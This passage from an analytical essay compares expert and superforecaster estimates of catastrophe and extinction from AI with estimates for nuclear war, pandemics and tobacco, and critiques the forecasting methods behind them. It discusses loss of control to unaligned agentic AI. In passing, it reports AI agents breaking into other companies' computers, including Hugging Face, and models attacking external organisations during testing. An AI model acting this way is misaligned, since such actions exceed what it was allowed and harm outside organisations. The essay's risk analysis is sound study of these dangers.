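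Multiplying these chances by the world population of 8.2 billion and by the healthy years each person would lose converts them into DALYs. The table uses both 40 years, roughly what the average person has left, and the 70 years implied by the nuclear figures. The last row uses Evan Hubinger's estimate, which covers only the next decade.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | DALYs at 40 years each | DALYs at 70 years each |
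|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (superforecasters) | 1.3 billion | 2.3 billion |
| 3% (AI specialists) | 9.8 billion | 17 billion |
| 10% (Hubinger) | 33 billion | 57 billion |

The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk would by itself barely put AI on the list, while Hubinger's would make AI the largest of the 17 threats, well ahead of obesity. AI would match obesity if the chance of extinction were somewhere between 4% and 7%. AI's place therefore depends almost entirely on whose judgement the commissioners used, and modelling diet or blood pressure more carefully would not make that judgement more reliable.

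The reported 10.4 billion is close to what the specialists' 3% would give. If the commissioners used the superforecasters' 0.4% instead, more than three quarters of the loss must come from disasters that leave survivors, such as an engineered pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people.

The age of the forecasts is a more serious weakness. Forecasters in 2022 had not seen ChatGPT, let alone agents breaking into other companies' computers. Newer evidence might have raised or lowered their estimates, but a report published in October 2026 would have been more convincing with forecasts from 2026. The commissioners partly address this by promising to update the assessment annually. According to Cribb, they also concede that their conclusion about the two extinction threats is "tenuous", a caveat that most headlines left out.

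### A steady toll and a single disaster

A steady toll and a small chance of extinction can have the same expected losses, and expected losses leave out later generations. The commission's accounting also counts fewer births as less disease. Dockrill reports that better education reduces the projected burden of disease partly by slowing population growth. By the same logic, an extinction in 2050 would remove all the illness forecast for the following 50 years. The commission expects the world to lose 246 billion DALYs between 2025 and 2100, or about 3.3 billion a year, so extinction would "save" around 160 billion. Nobody on the commission would call that a benefit, but a measure of illness and early death leaves out what is lost when there are no more people.

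The commissioners seem to have understood this, because they did not rank by DALYs alone. They drew a pyramid with nuclear conflict and malicious AI in a special tier for threats with "extinction potential", above 15 "major catastrophic" ones. This is a reasonable solution, but it gives readers two rankings to choose from, and they can quote whichever suits them. AI and nuclear war are at the top of the pyramid, while obesity ranks first by DALYs, followed among the major threats by low educational attainment and income inequality.

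The losses also differ by region, which world totals don't show. In richer regions most of the loss comes from conditions such as obesity and poor mental health, while in poorer ones low educational attainment matters more. A collapse of international health aid could cause up to 1.5 billion DALYs, nearly 70% of them in sub-Saharan Africa. A health minister there would be right to prioritize aid over AI for the next few years, regardless of the global ranking.

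Ibrahim Abubakar, an epidemiologist at University College London and a member of the commission, says the estimates are meant to show policymakers how much they could change by acting, not to frighten people. The programme for the Berlin session, World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, likewise called the work a framework for "prioritizing action". This is a good answer to the charge that the list mixes unlike things, because a government deciding where to spend money needs to compare obesity with pandemics, and a rough common unit is better than none.

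It is less convincing for AI, where people disagree about how much policy can change. The commission says there is "a realistic route to act" on every threat, but Cribb's summary of the report describes governments as almost powerless to understand or regulate AI, because private companies develop most of it. Both could be true if governments are weak now and could become stronger, but then the size of the avoidable loss depends on political changes that nobody has modelled.

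The figures can't be added together either. A person with obesity often has high blood pressure as well, and the commission may count the same lost years under each. An AI-made pandemic could also be counted under more than one threat, though the commission avoids some of this overlap by limiting its pandemic category to natural outbreaks.

### What counts as malicious AI

The report's account of the AI threat is broader than the label, which suggests that the commission considered only people who misuse AI, above all to make biological weapons. Cribb quotes a passage that lists several ways AI could cause disaster. People might use it to design deadly organisms, bring down governments or wreck the financial system, and false information generated by AI might spread through medicine and politics. The last item is "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general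 intelligence".

An AI system that escapes human control has no malicious user, so it fits badly under the heading. It is also unclear how much of the 10.4 billion DALYs comes from this danger. The forecasts quoted for AI concern extinction caused by AI in general, not only by misuse, so the figure probably covers more than the heading suggests. A government that read only the heading might spend everything on screening DNA orders and watching for terrorists, and do nothing about loss of control, the danger that worries Coxon and Hubinger most.

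The list is even less useful for judging the danger of research. It has no category for accidents that happen while developers are training or testing a model, although models attacked external organisations during such work three months before the launch. It also does not distinguish the risk existing models pose from the risk another year of work would add. Several of its largest entries, such as ageing and low educational attainment, are conditions rather than activities, so they are not really candidates for Coxon's "most dangerous human activity".

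Virology has no obvious place on the list either. If scientists made a flu strain more contagious without using AI, and it escaped from their laboratory, the pandemic would be neither natural nor the work of malicious AI. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate, a single laboratory doing such work would cause more than 100 million expected deaths over 75 years, nearly as many as the commission expects from nuclear war. That estimate is probably far too high, but even a much lower one would be a strong reason to give this research its own category.

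## Forecasts that compare AI with other catastrophes

The Lancet Commission took its probabilities for AI from a 2022 forecasting tournament. In that tournament, and in a larger panel in 2026, researchers asked the same people about both AI and other threats. Their answers are more relevant to Coxon's comparison than the commission's totals of lost health are.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 10% from AI, 3.3% from engineered pathogens, 0.1% from nuclear war and about one in six from all causes together. He defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and also a collapse or tyranny from which people never recover. His figures, which are one person's judgement, make AI a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause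 such a catastrophe.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to get estimates that participants had tested in debate. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and related subjects. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the institute hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to the same answers.

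Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. The institute offered prizes for persuasive written reasons. It could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for dates after 2030 it also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and scored how close they came. This method, called reciprocal scoring, is based on the assumption that people who can predict what other careful forecasters will conclude are more likely to be right themselves.

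A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The figures for pathogens come from a separate survey after the tournament, because funders worried that open discussion might spread dangerous information, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute.

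| Threat | Who forecast | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI | AI specialists | 12% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |
| Any cause | Experts | 20% | 6% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The order reverses because they expected most nuclear wars to leave many survivors. Dividing one column by the other, about one in six of their AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in 54 of their nuclear ones. (The division is rough, since the two medians may come from different people.)

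The order probably stays the same for the specialists, because the AI specialists' 12% is three times the superforecasters' figure for nuclear war, and experts and superforecasters disagreed less about nuclear war than about any other threat. Nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, less than a fifth of the AI specialists' figure for AI.

The period in Coxon's post ends in 2030. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by then, compared with 0.01% for AI. They put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, and AI specialists put it at 0.02%. Both figures are far below Evan Hubinger's estimate for the coming decade.

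The superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk came largely from doubt that the technology would arrive. During the tournament, the superforecasters who answered the later survey had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When asked in the survey to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070, they raised their figure to 1%. AI has since progressed faster than they expected. It reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025 and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. The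 superforecasters' estimates of AI risk should therefore be raised, perhaps about fourfold by their own reckoning, and nothing similar has happened to their estimates for nuclear war.

### The expert panel of 2026

The best current evidence comes from the institute's panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields, who make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

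The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, dealt with catastrophes, which the institute defined as in 2022. It asked for forecasts under different assumptions about progress by 2030. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's chances of a catastrophe directly caused by AI, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

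| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk by dividing each expert's figure for AI by the same expert's figure for all causes. The median share was 67% with rapid progress, more than all other causes combined, and roughly 30% with slow progress.

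The figures imply that everything except AI accounts for about 5% whether progress is rapid or slow. With rapid progress, subtracting AI's 10% from the total of 15% leaves 5%. With slow progress, if AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the rest is a little under 5%. Medians don't subtract exactly, but the experts seem to think faster progress makes AI more dangerous and leaves the other threats roughly unchanged.

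The 10% estimate assumes rapid AI progress, which most of the panel considers unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the previous wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with 2050 as the median date if that happens. That definition of AGI covered only non-physical work, which is less than the rapid scenario requires by 2030. Someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance and treats everything else as slow would get an overall risk of (0.25 × 10%) + (0.75 × 2%) = 4%, the same as the superforecasters' 2022 figure for nuclear war.

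AI has been moving faster than the panel expected. In the spring, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 a model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, succeeding four times out of five. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey had even closed. The experts also answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether any disaster would kill as much as a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and force governments to impose protections. A little evidence supports this. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, though only after their release.

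The experts also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Those who gave AI a large share of the risk argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI threats as substantial dangers in their own right. This is partly a disagreement about how to classify deaths, and the same deaths can be counted under both AI and another cause. The 67% may therefore overstate how much danger would disappear if AI did.

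The panel's 10% is slightly lower than the 12% that AI specialists gave in 2022, even though only the panel's forecast assumed rapid progress. Four years of fast progress is unlikely to have reassured people, so the difference probably comes from who took part.

None of these questions separates research from deployment. The panel's closest question was about a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. These causes mostly involve deployed AI, though the 2026 laboratory incidents show that a cyberattack can also start in a test.

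### The MIT study of 272 experts

Another survey produced much higher numbers because its threshold for a catastrophe was much lower. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and organisations took no extra precautions.

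A catastrophic outcome here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy or privacy. Tobacco kills a million people every 52 days, and the panel's definition requires about 800 times as many deaths. The two highest risks were AI with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, at 21%.

In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, five risks stayed above 10% with cost-effective precautions, and all 24 stayed above 5%. The 24 include exposure to toxic content and AI that performs worse for some groups of people, and it is hard to see how either could kill a million people in five years. The format may have helped keep the estimates high, since each expert had 100 points to spread over five levels of harm, and it is natural to put a few on every level. Saeri and colleagues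 warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group behind the study, compared the results with nuclear power and aviation, where "risks at that level would be treated as intolerable", according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The paper makes a similar claim about risk rules in general, citing two guides for American dams. Engineers who assess dams, reactors or aircraft have records of past failures and usually judge one site or design at a time. The 10% is a panel's average belief about a whole technology, and the disaster it refers to could be a purely financial loss. Thompson's comparison is still fair as a comment on attitudes, because regulators would not let operators carry on as usual if specialists in nuclear power or aviation thought a disaster this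 likely.

The study cannot show that AI is more dangerous than anything else, because the experts rated only AI risks. Readers also cannot add the 18 figures together, because the categories overlap. The study contains some indirect evidence about research. The experts held developers of general-purpose models highly responsible for nearly every risk, often because developers choose the design. Saeri and colleagues argue that for the worst harms, action by the companies and people who use the models would come too late.

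### What the forecasts imply for the claim

The break-even formula, p = DT/N, allows these forecasts to be compared with tobacco. At its present rate, tobacco would kill 525 million people in the 75 years to 2100. An activity would match that expected toll if it had a 6.4% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive today. Neither group in the 2022 tournament put extinction from AI that high. Ord's 10% estimate for AI covers a hundred years, which raises the break-even point to 8.5%, so his estimate exceeds it if extinction accounts for nearly all of the 10%.

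Catastrophes that leave survivors also count towards expected deaths. The next table gives a low figure for expected deaths if such catastrophes kill exactly a tenth of humanity, and a high figure if they kill almost everyone. The 2026 forecasts have no separate figure for extinction, so their low figures use an extinction probability of zero.

| Forecast to 2100 | Expected deaths, millions |
|---|---|
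| AI, superforecasters in 2022 | 46 to 175 |
| AI, specialists in 2022 | 320 to 984 |
| AI, 2026 panel with slow progress | 16 to 164 |
| AI, 2026 panel with rapid progress | 82 to 820 |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters in 2022 | 38 to 328 |
| Tobacco at its present rate | 525 |

By the superforecasters' estimates, Coxon is right about extinction but not about catastrophe. Which threat has more expected deaths depends on how many people die in the catastrophes that leave survivors. If those catastrophes kill the same share of people whatever their cause, AI ranks first only when that share is below about 14%. Famine models estimate that a full-scale nuclear war would kill far more than that, so nuclear war probably ranks first.

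The AI specialists' forecasts support Coxon's claim that AI is more dangerous than every other risk compared here, except possibly tobacco. The panel's forecasts for rapid AI progress also support it if the measure is catastrophe. For slow progress, it is unclear whether the panel would rank AI or nuclear war higher, because the published forecasts do not separate nuclear war from other causes. Tobacco exceeds the low figure in every row and the high figure in half of the AI rows.

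The panel's two scenarios also allow a rough estimate of how much faster progress adds to the risk. Moving from slow to rapid progress over the four and a half years to the end of 2030 adds 8 percentage points to the risk by 2100, or nearly 2 points for each year of faster progress. The superforecasters' 4% for nuclear war, spread over 78 years, is about 0.05 points a year. If the panel is right, a year of rapid AI progress adds far more danger than a year of keeping nuclear arsenals, which is close to what Coxon claims. But the experts compared two imagined worlds and did not estimate the effects of a particular slowdown. The rapid world also includes the widespread use of new models as well as the research that produced them.

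Bostrom would set this risk against longer lives, and his condition for launching a superintelligence can be adapted to the panel's numbers. If people now have 40 years left on average and every AI catastrophe kills everyone at once, rapid progress is better than slow progress when

(1 − 0.10) × L1 > (1 − 0.02) × 40

L1, the average number of years left with rapid progress, has to be at least 43.6, which is a gain of 3.6 years. In the summer of 2026 the same panel expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. People alive today might gain much less than those ten years, because most of the Americans who would enjoy them have not been born, and many forecasters expected the benefits to be uneven.

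### Guesses with percentages

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has put the risk at 10% to 20%. According to Axios, he also told CNN that anybody who estimates such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Amanda Shendruk (2026) calls these numbers "a hunch with a percent sign". She points out that the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on more than a century of aviation records, whereas AI has never caused an extinction. Public estimates therefore range from just above zero (Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive) to more than 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky).

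On the 38 tournament questions with known answers, the median forecast was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's, so Shendruk's further claim that averaging baseless numbers gives only "a single baseless number" is too sweeping. But the median did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend, and there is no such trend for human extinction.

A forecaster's short-term record doesn't help much either. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate on those 38 questions, and the institute found practically no link between a person's accuracy and their views on long-term risk. However, people who were good at predicting other participants' forecasts, a skill measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates of risk. The five AI specialists who were best at this put the probability of catastrophe from AI at 3%, a quarter of the figure for all AI specialists.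 But five is a very small sample, and reciprocal scoring may measure familiarity with other forecasters more than knowledge of AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of argument, with financial rewards for persuading others, barely changed either side's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since they would not face the embarrassment of having a forecast for 2100 checked. The most worried participants made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

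The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people with opposing views about AI risk to find near-term questions whose answers would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

The choice of respondents also matters. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and the movement has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. Some of the MIT study's experts also nominated themselves, and they rated only the risks they specialised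 in, which are probably the ones that worry them most.

The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than any of this. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, instead of as a percentage, their answers were about a million times lower. Superforecasters and experts are more used to small probabilities and should be less affected, but nobody had tested how much less.

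### Whether the insiders know best

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that reporters hardly questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from and assumed that the people who make the technology know best. Ball thinks the industry has spent years encouraging that assumption by presenting itself as a few geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand. He quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who has criticised "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Shendruk likewise thinks Hubinger's estimate draws its authority from his reputation, not from any method.

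This criticism is right about a large part of the claim. An alignment researcher knows how companies train models, what the unreleased ones can do and how often they misbehave. But whether such a model could kill everyone also depends on epidemics, supply chains, armies and governments, which someone who builds chatbots has no special knowledge of. Comparing AI with nuclear war also requires knowing about nuclear war. Hubinger's testimony is therefore good evidence that developers cannot yet control a superintelligence, but weak evidence for a particular chance of extinction.

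People who fear AI are also more likely to choose a career in alignment, so alignment teams can be expected to worry. Ball and Shendruk suspect that talk of doom helps the industry. It may help a company, but that motive doesn't explain Coxon's behaviour well, because he lost his Anthropic shares by leaving. Even so, a sincere insider can give an inaccurate number.

### Why use rough probabilities at all

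In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that percentages make speculation look more rigorous than it is. They note that governments don't worry much about extinction by alien invasion, although nobody can rule that out. Narayanan did help write the 2025 paper on the expert panel, but most of the panel's questions are about nearer outcomes that are easier to measure.

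If their objection means that nobody can support a figure of 10%, it also means that nobody can support one close to zero. A government that leaves AI research alone is acting as though the risk were small enough to accept. The objection would also rule out most estimates for nuclear war, which rest largely on judgement too, but few people conclude that governments should ignore that danger.

Comparisons are also more trustworthy than the numbers behind them. In the tournament, people who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so some of the difference between two people is general pessimism. Much of that cancels out when each person's figure for AI is divided by their figure for everything else. General pessimism therefore affects the panel's shares of 67% and 30% less than the 10% and 2% figures. This solves only part of the problem, because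 experts and superforecasters still disagreed more about AI than about any other threat.

People may not need a precise probability to make a decision. After the tournament, the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI one. Hadshar suggests they saw AI as underfunded. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet working on any of the threats, the superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second.
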